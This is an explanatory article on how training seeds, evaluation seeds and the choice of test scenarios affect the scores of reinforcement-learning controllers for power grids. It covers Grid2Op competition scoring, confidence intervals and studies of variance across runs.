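# Run-to-run and scenario variance in testing reinforcement-learning controllers for critical infrastructure

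## Learned controllers, test scenarios and what a score measures

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train controllers for power grids, buildings, computer networks and other systems whose failure has serious consequences, and they test these controllers in simulation before considering deployment. The test score depends partly on chance, so a difference between two published scores can come from luck. Two training runs of the same code produce different controllers, and a single controller may work in one week's weather and fail in the next.

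The most detailed public evidence concerns electricity transmission. RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, maintains an open-source simulator called Grid2Op. Since 2020, the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions have used Grid2Op to test whether teams' programs can keep a simulated grid running.

### A controller for a power grid

Electricity spreads over a network according to physical laws, so operators cannot send it from a chosen power station to a chosen town. Every line has a thermal limit on how much power it can carry. When a line drops out, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying generators to change their output, or by changing the layout of the network, which costs almost nothing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025)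 describes two ways to change the layout. Line switching disconnects or reconnects a line. Bus splitting works inside a substation, where lines, generators and consumers attach to conductors called busbars. Moving some of them to a second busbar turns one junction into two and reroutes power. Networks can have a very large number of possible layouts, and the one used in a 2020 competition allowed more than 70,000 discrete actions.

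A reinforcement-learning controller works in a loop. At time step *t* it receives the state *s<sub>t</sub>* of the grid: the load on each line, the output of each generator, the demand and the current layout. It picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*, which might measure the spare capacity left on the lines. The rule for picking actions is the policy, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected discounted return,

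E[ r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + … ],

where the discount factor γ, 0.99 in the experiments of van der Sar and colleagues, makes early rewards count slightly more than late ones.

Training starts from random weights, so the first actions are close to arbitrary and the grid soon collapses. In actor-critic algorithms, a common family, a second network estimates the return to expect from each state. The algorithm makes an action more probable in similar states if it led to a higher return than estimated, and less probable if the return was lower. After many thousands of these corrections, training stops and the weights stay fixed. The result is a controller, which is what a grid operator would deploy. The algorithm, its settings and its training data make up the training method, which produces a different controller in each run.

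Few grid controllers consist of a neural network alone, and every solution that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed also contains hand-written rules. A typical rule runs the neural network only when some line reaches about 95% of its limit, and otherwise leaves the grid alone. Most steps of a test may therefore involve no learned decision, and the outcome can depend on the few steps when a line is near its limit.

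### One test episode

In the final format of the 2020 competitions, a scenario covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. It fixes the demand at every consumption point, the planned output of every generator and the maintenance calendar. RTE's scenario generator builds these series from data on weather, consumption and power stations (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*). The controller does not know their future values.

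At each step the controller proposes an action, and the simulator replaces any action that breaks the rules with "do nothing". The simulator then computes the flow on every line. Under the default settings that van der Sar and colleagues used, a line disconnects automatically after more than two consecutive steps above its limit, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. The controller then cannot reconnect the line for ten steps. Meanwhile, the line's power shifts to neighbouring lines, which can overload them and start a cascade.

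Maintenance takes lines out of service on announced dates. In a worked example from Grid2Op, on a grid of 36 substations, one line goes into maintenance at step 1,260 and two other lines overload immediately. For about eight hours, the controller cannot reconnect the line. Afterwards the line stays disconnected until the controller reconnects it, so a controller that doesn't do this operates a weaker grid for the rest of the week.

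Other outages come without warning. The simulator generates them with an opponent, a component that disconnects lines to imitate storms, equipment faults or attacks. In the same tutorial, the opponent disconnects a line at step 96 for 48 steps, or four hours. The timing is known in advance only because the tutorial fixes the seed, a number that sets the starting point of a random-number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same sequence of events. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* page lists ten lines that the opponent could attack in the robustness track of the 2020 competition, at most once a day and for four hours each time.

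The source code for one Grid2Op opponent draws the time of each attack at random and samples the line to attack according to how heavily loaded each line is. A controller's earlier actions affect those loads, so two controllers tested with the same seed can face different outages. This makes it harder to test them under the same conditions.

The episode ends when the scenario is complete or as soon as some demand goes unmet, which counts as a collapse. The simplest measure of the outcome is the survival rate, the share of the scenario's steps completed before collapse. A grid that fails at step 1,512 of 2,016 has a survival rate of 75%. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to episodes that last a month.

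### From an episode to a competition score

Teams in L2RPN design their own training rewards, which differ from the test score and vary widely. Of the solutions van der Sar and colleagues list, one gives one point per step survived, while another gives 500 for finishing and subtracts 300 for a collapse. Average reward is therefore a poor basis for comparing papers. The competition scores all entrants with the same formula, which starts from a monetary amount.

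For each scenario, Grid2Op's published scoring code adds up the operating cost until the episode ends. If the grid has collapsed, it adds the cost of all the demand left unserved, valued at the price of the most expensive generator. It then converts the total into points by linear interpolation between four anchors.

| Points | Outcome that defines the anchor |
|---|---|
| −100 | Immediate blackout: the whole demand of the scenario goes unserved |
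| 0 | The cost of a controller that does nothing, including unserved demand if the grid collapses |
| 80 | The scenario completed, at the cost of a reference run with automatic overload disconnection switched off |
| 100 | The scenario completed with energy losses also minimised |

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe the top anchor as a further 20% saving in operating cost. Between 0 and 80 points, a controller with cost *C* scores 80 × (*C*<sub>0</sub> − *C*) / (*C*<sub>0</sub> − *C*<sub>80</sub>), where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of doing nothing and *C*<sub>80</sub> is the cost of the reference run. A controller can therefore get a respectable score on a scenario despite a blackout. For example, if doing nothing costs 500 units and the reference run costs 100, a controller that lets the grid collapse late in the week, at a total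 cost of 200, scores 60.

The anchors also vary between scenarios. In a quiet week, doing nothing may complete the scenario, and the code then drops the 80-point anchor for finishing safely. In *0 Score Issue*, competitor djmax008 (2020) asked why a submission that had finished a scenario without a blackout scored zero. The organiser replied that doing nothing would also have finished it, and that the submission had not reduced the losses.

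The final ranking in 2020 used the average over 24 weekly scenarios. If a controller's score on one scenario rises from 0 to 80, its average rises by 3.3 points, while second and third place in one track of that competition were only 0.06 points apart. The 2023 scoring code from Grid2Op gives operating cost a weight of 60%, the quality of the controller's alerts 25% and the use of renewable energy 15%, so a 2023 score measures something different from a 2020 score and the two can't be compared directly.

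### Where chance enters

A research team makes random draws between writing the training code and publishing a score, most of them without noticing. They come from three sources: the training seed, which fixes the random choices in one training run; the scenario; and the evaluation seed, which fixes the random events that remain when a finished controller runs on a given scenario.

| Random draw | Source of chance |
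|---|---|
| Weather, demand, generation and maintenance dates in the generated series | Scenario |
| Which series go into the training set and which into the test set | Scenario |
| Initial weights of the neural networks | Training seed |
| Order of the training scenarios and the starting point within each | Training seed |
| Actions tried out during training | Training seed |
| Opponent outages during training | Training seed |
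| Grouping of past experience into batches for each weight update | Training seed |
| Opponent outages during the test | Evaluation seed |
| Random choices by the finished controller, if its policy still draws actions from probabilities | Evaluation seed |

The split between training and test series needs care because it also determines what the controller learns from. A team that draws a new split for every training run changes two sources of variation at once and cannot separate their effects afterwards. The table omits tuning and the choice of which run to publish because people make those decisions deliberately, though usually based on noisy scores.

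Grid2Op's *Runner*, the tool that runs tests, has separate settings for the scenario, the simulator's seed and the controller's seed, so a tester can control these sources of variation separately. The two seed settings together make up the evaluation seed, and if the tester leaves them empty, the tool fixes no seeds. According to Grid2Op's *Environment* page, the simulator's seed governs both the opponent and the component that supplies the time series. If that component picks scenarios at random, a new seed can also change the scenario, so a tester who wants to vary only the outages must specify the scenario explicitly.

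### Four claims behind one number

A result such as "the controller survived 87% of steps" can support several claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a claim about one trained controller is different from a claim about the method used to train it. In the 2022 competition that Serré and colleagues describe, teams trained controllers on their own machines and submitted them, and the organisers ran them on unseen scenarios. Each rank therefore applies to a single trained controller and does not show whether the same code, trained again, would have done as well.

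Van der Sar and colleagues trained their baseline method five times with different seeds and tested all five controllers on a 14-substation grid without an opponent. On average, the controllers survived 87.31% of steps and completed 78.6% of scenarios. These averages show how the method tends to perform, but any one of the five controllers may have scored well above or below them. They are useful to an operator who expects to retrain every year as the grid changes, whereas an operator about to install a particular controller needs the results for that controller.

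The other distinction is between performance on a fixed scenario set and performance in future operation. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tests on 100 held-out scenarios, each about three weeks long. A tester can run all 100 to measure how a controller performs on them, but predicting how it will perform on a grid next year means treating them as a sample from a larger set of possible scenarios, and a different 100 would have given a different average.

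Together the two divisions give four claims, each exposed to its own sources of chance.

| | On this fixed scenario set | In future operation |
|---|---|---|
| This controller | Evaluation seeds | Scenarios and evaluation seeds |
| This training method | Training seeds and evaluation seeds | Training seeds, scenarios and evaluation seeds |

The claim about one controller on a fixed set of scenarios is the easiest to establish. If there is no opponent and the controller always takes its most probable action, the result does not depend on chance, so a single pass gives the exact answer. When chance does affect the result, a single pass can mislead. *Memory or a Clock? (2026)* re-tested 30 trained networks of one type with new evaluation seeds in a small grid world, a maze-like toy task that does not model infrastructure. The verdict on whether the network had learned the task changed for 8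 of the 30, even though their weights were the same.

When a claim is about a training method, running more test scenarios cannot replace training more controllers. A thousand scenarios run on one controller measure that controller very precisely but do not test the others the method could have produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, applies the same principle to the number of seeds an experiment needs, which can be determined only from the spread across independent training runs, not from the variation within one evaluation.

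Using statistical formulas to make claims about future operation also requires treating the test scenarios as a random sample of future weeks. The organisers chose the 24 scenarios of 2020 by hand, two for each month, to represent the various problems that operators meet. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the average score over these scenarios may differ from the average over ordinary weeks. The formulas also do not correct for differences between the simulator and a real grid.

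### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a team trains five controllers with one method, changing only the training seed, and tests each on the same 100 scenarios. Their average survival rates, invented for this example, are 70, 78, 82, 86 and 94%.

The mean, their sum divided by five, is 82%. The standard deviation measures how far individual controllers typically lie from the mean. The differences from the mean are −12, −4, 0, 4 and 12, and their squares add up to 320. Dividing by four, one less than the number of controllers, gives a variance of 80. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 8.9 percentage points. Training more controllers would estimate this figure more accurately but would not tend to shrink it, because it describes how much the controllers produced by the method differ.

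The standard error measures the expected size of the chance error in the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent results, which here is 8.9 / √5 = 4.0 points. Halving it takes four times as many training runs, from five to 20.

To compute a 95% confidence interval, the tester multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on the number of results (2.78 for five, close to 1.96 for very many) and extends the interval by that amount on either side of the mean. Here the interval is 82 ± 11.1, or about 71 to 93%. If many teams repeated the whole experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the method's true mean, provided the results are independent and roughly bell-shaped. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-system control, also reports 95% intervals from five training seeds but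 computes them with the bootstrap, which recalculates the mean over many random resamples of the observed results.

A small sample can make a result look more precise than it is. If the team had stopped after the three runs that scored 78, 82 and 86%, the interval would have been 82 ± 9.9, narrower than with all five. The same thing happened on two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks outside infrastructure. The interval from 3 seeds was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

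The most common mistake is to count test results instead of controllers. The team in the example has 500 test results, but the 100 results from each controller share that controller's strengths and faults, so a claim about the training method has only five independent samples. Dividing by √500 would therefore make the standard error too small. The interval from 71 to 93% also doesn't apply to future weeks. All five controllers faced the same 100 scenarios, so the spread among them doesn't show how much the method's average would change on another hundred.

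## Why identical training runs produce different controllers

A reinforcement-learning program generates its own training data. The controller acts, the simulator responds, and the program uses the record to update the controller's weights. Two runs with slightly different weights choose slightly different actions, so they collect different data, which can push their weights further apart. The same code with the same settings can therefore produce a good controller with one training seed and a useless one with the next.

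### How a small difference grows

In a hypothetical example, two training runs on a power grid differ only in their seed. Early in the first scenario, a line reaches 97% of its limit. Neither network has learned anything yet, so both spread probability almost evenly over hundreds of actions. The first run randomly draws a bus split that relieves the line, and the grid survives until the evening peak. The second draws an action that overloads a neighbouring line, and the grid collapses within the hour. The first run now has most of a day of varied grid states to learn from, and its next update makes the helpful bus split more probable. The second has at most a dozen steps to learn from, all leading to a collapse and none from the evening.

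In symbols, update number *k* changes the weights θ<sub>k</sub> to

θ<sub>k+1</sub> = θ<sub>k</sub> + α g(θ<sub>k</sub>, D<sub>k</sub>),

where D<sub>k</sub> is the current batch of data, g is the direction of change that the algorithm computes from it, and α is the step size. In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers such as labelled photographs, D<sub>k</sub> comes from a data set that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the policy with weights θ<sub>k</sub> produces D<sub>k</sub>. A difference in the weights therefore affects the next update both through the calculation and through the data. Actor-critic algorithms add another route, because the critic's own estimates help to set the targets for later training. An early error in the critic can feed into everything that follows.

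Some algorithms dampen the feedback by drawing their batches from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so that each update uses data from many earlier versions of the policy. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, recommends a replay buffer for smoothing short-term swings but warns against making it too large, since forgetting bad behaviour can also help a learner escape it.

Training involves many random draws after the initial weights are set. Exploration, in which the controller deliberately tries uncertain actions, adds new draws at every step. The order of the scenarios adds more randomness. A run that starts with several difficult winter weeks produces a long series of short, failed episodes before the controller can do anything useful. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses separate random-number generators for exploration,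 batch selection and the random number of idle steps at the start of an episode, so that a researcher can change one source of chance and hold the others fixed.

### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

If the seed controls every random draw, repeating a run with the same seed should produce the same controller. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) tested this on a simulated drone that learns to hover. Five runs with the same seed had identical weights at every saved checkpoint and at the end of training. Five runs with different seeds had a mean final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean. All the controllers faced the same 20 test episodes and took no random actions, so the spread came from training.

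That result depended on a simulator that waits for each action before it advances. More often, the controller and the simulator exchange messages through separate software, and an action may arrive several physics steps late. Haridevan and colleagues repeated one flight 100 times this way, and the flight paths diverged even though every trial began in the same state.

Hardware can also prevent a training run from repeating exactly. Computers round each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which the processor adds them. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Deep-learning libraries offer deterministic settings that fix the order, but these can slow training and may not cover every operation.

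Reinforcement learning can amplify rounding errors enough to change the outcome of training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) documents this for language models. With the seed fixed, changing only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces redirected training and changed whether the finished models disclosed their own failures. Runs restored from an identical saved state at step 150, with the same data order, also diverged, although only the later random outputs differed. The evidence is about text generation, not control, but it shows that two runs can diverge well after the start.

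A fixed seed helps researchers find bugs and repeat each other's results. It doesn't make a training method more reliable, because it selects one of the many controllers the method could have produced.

### Why supervised learning varies less

Random initial weights, the order of the data and low-level rounding also affect ordinary deep learning, according to the review of earlier work in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026). For *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), researchers removed all random noise from the training of two identical supervised networks, then changed as little as one weight in one of them. A change early in training reliably led the networks to different solutions, but the same change later did not.

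Supervised networks with different weights usually reach similar accuracy. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 networks on each of three image tasks (recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and detecting objects). The runs' accuracy curves nearly coincided, because every network on a task had to fit the same images. Reinforcement-learning runs have no such shared dataset, so a controller that never gets beyond Monday morning in training has no data from the rest of the week to correct it.

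Larger disturbances may do more harm late in training than early. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) deliberately disturbed training at different points. Runs often recovered from disturbances in the first 10 to 30% of training, while those in the last 10 to 30% frequently caused a collapse that training could not repair. These interventions were larger than a change to one weight, so the result doesn't contradict *The Butterfly Effect*. A run that looks healthy halfway through can therefore still fail.

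### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Most studies train too few controllers to show the shape of the distribution, but Tanaka and Mahmood trained 11,800. They used two common algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, mostly robots that balance, swim, walk or reach for a target. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects fresh experience with the current policy, makes limited updates and then discards the data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. They ran each algorithm 100 times per task with different seeds, for 10 million steps per run with PPO and 1 million with SAC.

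A run's score was its average return over all training episodes. Some of the 118 score distributions looked roughly bell-shaped, others had a long tail on one side, and others had two separate peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution at the usual 5% threshold.

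The clearest case was a task in which the controller must swing a pendulum upright. About 30% of the PPO runs failed, scoring near zero. The shaded band that many papers print, one standard deviation either side of the mean, did not include these runs.

Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 fail and score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 368, so the band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 192 to 928. It excludes every failed run and extends well above the best score. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrower, from about 487 to 633, and no run scored near it. This interval describes only the method's average score. If 30% of runs still failed in a sample of 10,000, the interval would be about a tenth as wide.

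Tanaka and Mahmood therefore propose a measure based on percentiles. They sort the runs by score, take the distance between the 5th and the 95th percentile, and divide it by the range of possible scores on the task:

min-max IPR-90 = 100% × (P<sub>95</sub> − P<sub>5</sub>) / (M − m).

IPR stands for inter-percentile range, and M and m are the highest and lowest possible scores or, where theory gives no limits, the highest and lowest returns observed in the experiments. In the simplified example, with scores from 0 to 1,000, the measure is 80%. The suggested benchmark for acceptable variation is 5%, the largest value in the supervised experiments.

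The reinforcement-learning results were far above that. The table gives averages over 21 tasks and adds two algorithms from the TD-MPC family, which learn a model of the task and use it to plan ahead. It excludes 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored under 200 out of 1,000 even at its 95th percentile, because runs that all fail have a misleadingly small spread.

| Algorithm | Min-max IPR-90, all training episodes | Min-max IPR-90, last 100,000 steps |
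|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| SAC | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18.2% | 17.5% |

For PPO and SAC, the spread between runs was larger at the end of training (last column) than in the averages over the whole of training. Those averages penalise runs that learn slowly but end up just as good, so some of the spread in them might be harmless, but runs that catch up would not explain a larger spread at the end. The late figures still come from episodes during training, whereas an operator would want separate tests of the finished controllers.

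A higher average score does not imply a narrower spread between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood compared the algorithm DQN with its successor, Rainbow, on five Atari video games. The median score rose from 23% to 57% of the scale, and even Rainbow's weak runs beat DQN's strong ones, but the spread fell only from 17% to 14%.

The percentile measure is hard to estimate from few runs. With 100 runs, the 5th percentile depends on a handful of results, and with five runs it is little more than the worst score. If a failure affects 30% of controllers, five runs would miss it about one time in six (0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.17). Tolerance intervals account for this by widening the range when there are few runs, but they are harder to interpret.

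### The search for a cause

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained ten controllers for a simulated running robot with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms. A statistical test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.0016, even though the groups differed only in their seeds. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the test used whole learning curves, whose successive points are not independent, and because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. The demonstration still shows how easily a comparison of five runs against five can suggest an improvement that doesn't exist.

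Henderson and colleagues also compared three published versions of TRPO with the same settings. The versions' average returns on the running task were 1,939, 834 and 205. They differed in details that their papers left out, so for comparing results they count as different training methods, and the gap between them is not run-to-run variation.

Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) described an early explanation in *Let's Play Again*: poor initial weights or unlucky early actions could lead a run to a local optimum, a mediocre strategy that every small change makes worse. Their experiments with ten seeds on Atari games found skewed and two-peaked scores but did not isolate the cause.

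Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested the explanation directly. They used an actor-critic algorithm that controls simulated robots from camera images, and chose five tasks on which scores varied especially widely between runs. On a walking task, most of the 40 runs did well, but a few never learned to walk, and these outliers accounted for most of the variance. For each task, they also trained ten pairs of controllers. The two controllers in a pair shared their initial weights and first experience, but all later random draws differed. The correlation between the scores within a pair was close to zero, although the scores should have been similar if some starting points were good and others bad.

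This result complicates the account of feedback but does not refute it. Differences that arise later in training can also grow, and in these experiments the starting point alone did not decide how a run would end. Bjorck and colleagues also ruled out an oversensitive task as the explanation, because a good controller's score declined gradually when they replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones.

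They traced the failures to the network's last step, which passes a number *z* through the function tanh. This squeezes any value into the range from −1 to 1, the limits of what a robot joint can do. The size of each weight update depends on the slope of tanh, which is 1 at *z* = 0 but only about 0.0002 at *z* = 5. In the failed runs, *z* had become so large that the controller always pushed its joints as hard as possible in one direction or the other, and the learning signal had almost vanished. All runs seemed to begin in this condition, but most escaped it during training and only the failed ones did not.

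*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that heavy training on the first few interactions can permanently damage later learning. The data collected by such a damaged learner were still good enough to learn from, so the fault in that experiment lay in the network. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later shift in research from the general idea of overfitting to early data towards measurable causes, such as neurons that have stopped responding and weights that grow too large. A team can monitor these quantities during training and stop or repair a failing run, but discarding bad runs changes the training method, and the team should report results for the changed method.

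### What narrows the spread

If exploding values inside the network cause failed runs, normalisation should help, because it keeps those values in bounds by rescaling the signals at a chosen layer. Bjorck and colleagues scaled the features in the second-to-last layer to a fixed length. Doing this in the network that picks the actions reduced the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 8, and the average standard deviation over the five tasks from 181 to 84. When they normalised both networks and made two other changes, again training 40 controllers per task, the average standard deviation fell to 82 and the average reward rose from 405 to 594. With further adjustments, the standard deviation across 21 tasks was less than a third of its original level.

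The improvement in reward matters as much as the smaller spread, because a method can have a small spread simply by performing badly in every run. Spectral normalisation, one of the techniques Bjorck and colleagues tried, cut the average standard deviation to 105 but also cut the average reward to 279.

The remedy does not work for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood added the same normalisation, a more common type called layer normalisation, and both together to PPO and SAC. PPO's runs became more alike or better overall, especially with both types, while SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They kept the default settings, so retuning might have helped SAC. SAC's runs may also vary for a reason that normalisation doesn't address.

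Another idea is to start from a network that already behaves sensibly, such as one trained to imitate an expert or a rule-based program, so that every run lasts long enough to collect useful data. The closest experiment tests this only indirectly. Bjorck and colleagues copied the image-processing layers of a successful run into new networks and trained the rest from scratch. The average standard deviation barely changed, from 181 to 174, and the average reward fell. Good image features were therefore not enough to reduce the variance much. But the new networks still had to learn how to act, which imitation would have taught them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an imitation-trained start would help.

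The third approach has evidence from a power grid. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained PPO controllers on a Grid2Op network with five substations, with and without an opponent. They presented the grid to the neural network in three ways: as a plain list of measurements, as a graph of substations, and as a graph of individual elements such as generators and lines. They ran each of the six combinations five times and tested on 20 scenarios, 18 of which they had also used for training.

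The measure of stability is the number of training steps after which a controller completes a given scenario in every check. The checks use no opponent and no exploration. A run that never reaches that point counts as 6 million steps, the length of training. The results on the first scenario were as follows:

| Presentation of the grid | Trained without an opponent, million steps (mean ± standard deviation) | Trained with an opponent, million steps (mean ± standard deviation) |
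|---|---|---|
| List of measurements | 1.34 ± 2.61 | 0.25 ± 0.15 |
| Graph of substations | 0.78 ± 0.70 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Graph of elements | 1.60 ± 2.47 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |

Training with an opponent made the controllers stable sooner and reduced the differences between runs, probably because the opponent's outages force every run through a wider range of grid states. Each run then depends less on which states it happens to reach by itself. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues introduce the opponent partly to add this variety.

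The standard deviations larger than the mean suggest outliers. For the graph of elements without an opponent, the figures fit four runs that became stable after about 0.5 million steps and a fifth that never did. The opponent did not remove all such cases. With it, the graph of elements took 0.9 ± 1.8 million steps to become stable on two of the training scenarios, which fits four runs at about 0.1 million and one at about 4 million. This pattern has to be inferred from the published means and standard deviations, whereas a list of the five results would have shown it directly.

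The measure also describes how quickly a method becomes reliable on particular scenarios, most of which appeared in training. A small spread in that speed doesn't guarantee that the finished controllers would perform alike on new weeks or a larger grid.

### From robots to power grids

The feedback between a controller and its data exists wherever reinforcement learning trains by interaction, including in infrastructure, but the size of its effect in robotics may not hold elsewhere. Even among robotics tasks, the spread in results depends heavily on the algorithm and the task. Henderson and colleagues found that the algorithm DDPG beat all the others on a stable running robot but did poorly on a less stable hopping robot, where exploration causes sudden falls that end the episode.

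A power grid resembles the hopping robot in that a single wrong action can end the scenario early, so a weak controller loses the data it would need to improve. The gradual decline that Bjorck and colleagues saw when they inserted random actions may therefore not occur on a heavily loaded grid. But the hand-written rules that take no action on a quiet grid limit how much two controllers can differ. These rules might narrow the spread between runs or concentrate it in the few steps when the neural network takes over.

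The fault in the tanh function may not appear in grid controllers, because many of them choose from a list of actions instead of setting a continuous force. A related problem can arise if the network assigns nearly all its probability to one action, because it then rarely tries anything else and learns slowly. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues give their controllers a small reward for keeping the choice varied, which works against this.

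Infrastructure experiments with five seeds can reveal a large spread between runs, but they can't measure it precisely. The five-substation study, van der Sar and colleagues' baseline on 14 substations and *PowerZooJax* all used five seeds. If one of five runs fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate extends from below 1% to about 72%. The robotics figure of 30% comes from one pendulum task and can't be used as an estimate for grid controllers, but it gives grid researchers a reason to look for a separate cluster of failed controllers and to publish every run's score so that others can see whether there is one.

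## How the choice of test scenarios changes scores and rankings

A controller's weights are fixed once training ends, but its score still depends on the test scenarios. Every controller scores higher on a set with more calm weeks and fewer difficult ones. Rankings can also change, because a controller that handles heavy winter demand well may handle sudden outages badly.

### How researchers generate and choose scenarios

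Recorded demand and weather make the most realistic scenarios, but few grids or buildings have enough years of records to train and test a controller, so researchers generate additional scenarios. A typical generator for power grids starts from the daily, weekly and seasonal patterns in the records. It adds random weather, correlated over time and between neighbouring places, then schedules power stations to meet the resulting demand. Each new random seed produces different series with similar statistics. If those statistics leave out a kind of event, it may never appear, however many scenarios researchers generate.

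Another method adds noise to an existing year. Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *One Agent per Zone*, did this to test heating and cooling controllers for an office building. They started from a typical meteorological year, a standard weather file that combines real months close to the long-term average, and perturbed its temperature and humidity. The temperature noise comes from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which in discrete steps has the form

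n<sub>t+1</sub> = a n<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>,

where n<sub>t</sub> is the deviation from the original temperature at step *t*, *a* is a constant between 0 and 1, and ε<sub>t</sub> is a new random shock. Each deviation keeps part of the previous one, so a warm spell persists instead of vanishing at the next step. With a noise level of 1.5 °C and five seeds, the method gave five versions of the same year. They share its basic sequence of hot and cold periods, so they probably differ less than five real years would.

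Testers choose their scenarios in different ways. Van der Sar and colleagues used 80% of their scenarios for training and kept 10% for the final comparison of controllers. The organisers of the 2020 power-grid competition picked two weeks from each month by hand, which fixed the mix of seasons.

The mix of seasons in the test set can change a controller's score substantially. In an invented example, a controller averages 20 points on winter weeks (November to March) and 70 on the other weeks. A tester who draws 24 weeks at random from the whole year gets ten winter weeks on average, which gives an expected score of 49. But the number of winter weeks has a standard deviation of 2.4, and each extra one lowers the score by 2.1 points, so the season mix alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 5 points. Taking two weeks from every month removes this source of variation, but weeks within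 the same month still differ.

### Why a few scenarios can decide a score

Scenarios that every controller completes, or that every controller fails early, add nearly the same amount to each controller's average score, so the ranking depends on the other scenarios. Suppose two controllers both complete nine of 24 scenarios and both fail early on another nine. Of the remaining six, controller A completes four and controller B completes two. If a completed scenario earns 80 points and a failed one earns none, A's average is 6.7 points higher. If A had completed one fewer and B one more, they would have tied.

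A scenario's difficulty depends partly on the controller. A common measure of difficulty is how long the grid survives without intervention. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 training method that combines this measure with the controller's past performance and trains more often on the episodes it rates as hard. Testers can use the same information to check whether a scenario set contains enough moderately difficult cases to tell good controllers apart. Tests that deliberately seek out dangerous cases serve a different purpose, and their average scores don't reflect performance in ordinary operation.

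### Thirty evaluations of the same grid controllers

In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) measured how much scores can vary on a fixed set of scenarios. They ran six controllers on the 24 test scenarios from the robustness track of the 2020 competition, using 30 evaluation seeds. For each seed, the simulated opponent disconnected lines in a different pattern. They chose this design after noticing that the seed strongly affected their results, and settled on 30 seeds as a compromise between statistical reliability and computing time.

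Lehna and colleagues started from the entry that came second in that track, by a team called Binbinchen. It contained a rule-based controller that waits until a line exceeds 90% of its limit, simulates up to 208 possible changes to the grid and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum line load. They added two rules. The N-1 rule, named after a standard principle of grid operation, looks for changes that would keep the grid stable even if it then lost one more line. For each candidate change, it simulates the loss of each line in a chosen set and records the worst overload, then chooses the change for which that overload is smallest. The reversion rule returns substations to their original layout when all lines are below 80% of their limits and a simulation shows an improvement.

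The learned controller was trained with PPO, starting from the weights of a neural network that imitated the rule-based controller. It could choose from 508 actions, including 300 that the N-1 search had found, while hand-written rules still handled line reconnection and reversion. The other two controllers were a do-nothing baseline and an existing expert system.

| Controller | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds | Lowest and highest score |
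|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 | 16.95 and 35.96 |
| Original rules | 38.44 | 4.19 | 30.46 and 47.42 |
| Original rules with N-1 | 41.88 | 4.11 | 34.54 and 51.61 |
| Rules with N-1 and reversion | 48.90 | 4.67 | 41.80 and 58.23 |
| Learned controller with N-1 actions and reversion | 49.12 | 4.08 | 41.82 and 58.69 |

For a single controller, the best and worst seeds scored about 16 to 19 points apart. Each score is an average over 24 scenarios, which removes much of the random variation. If the outages in different scenarios are independent, a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points in the average implies a standard deviation of roughly 20 points in a typical single scenario.

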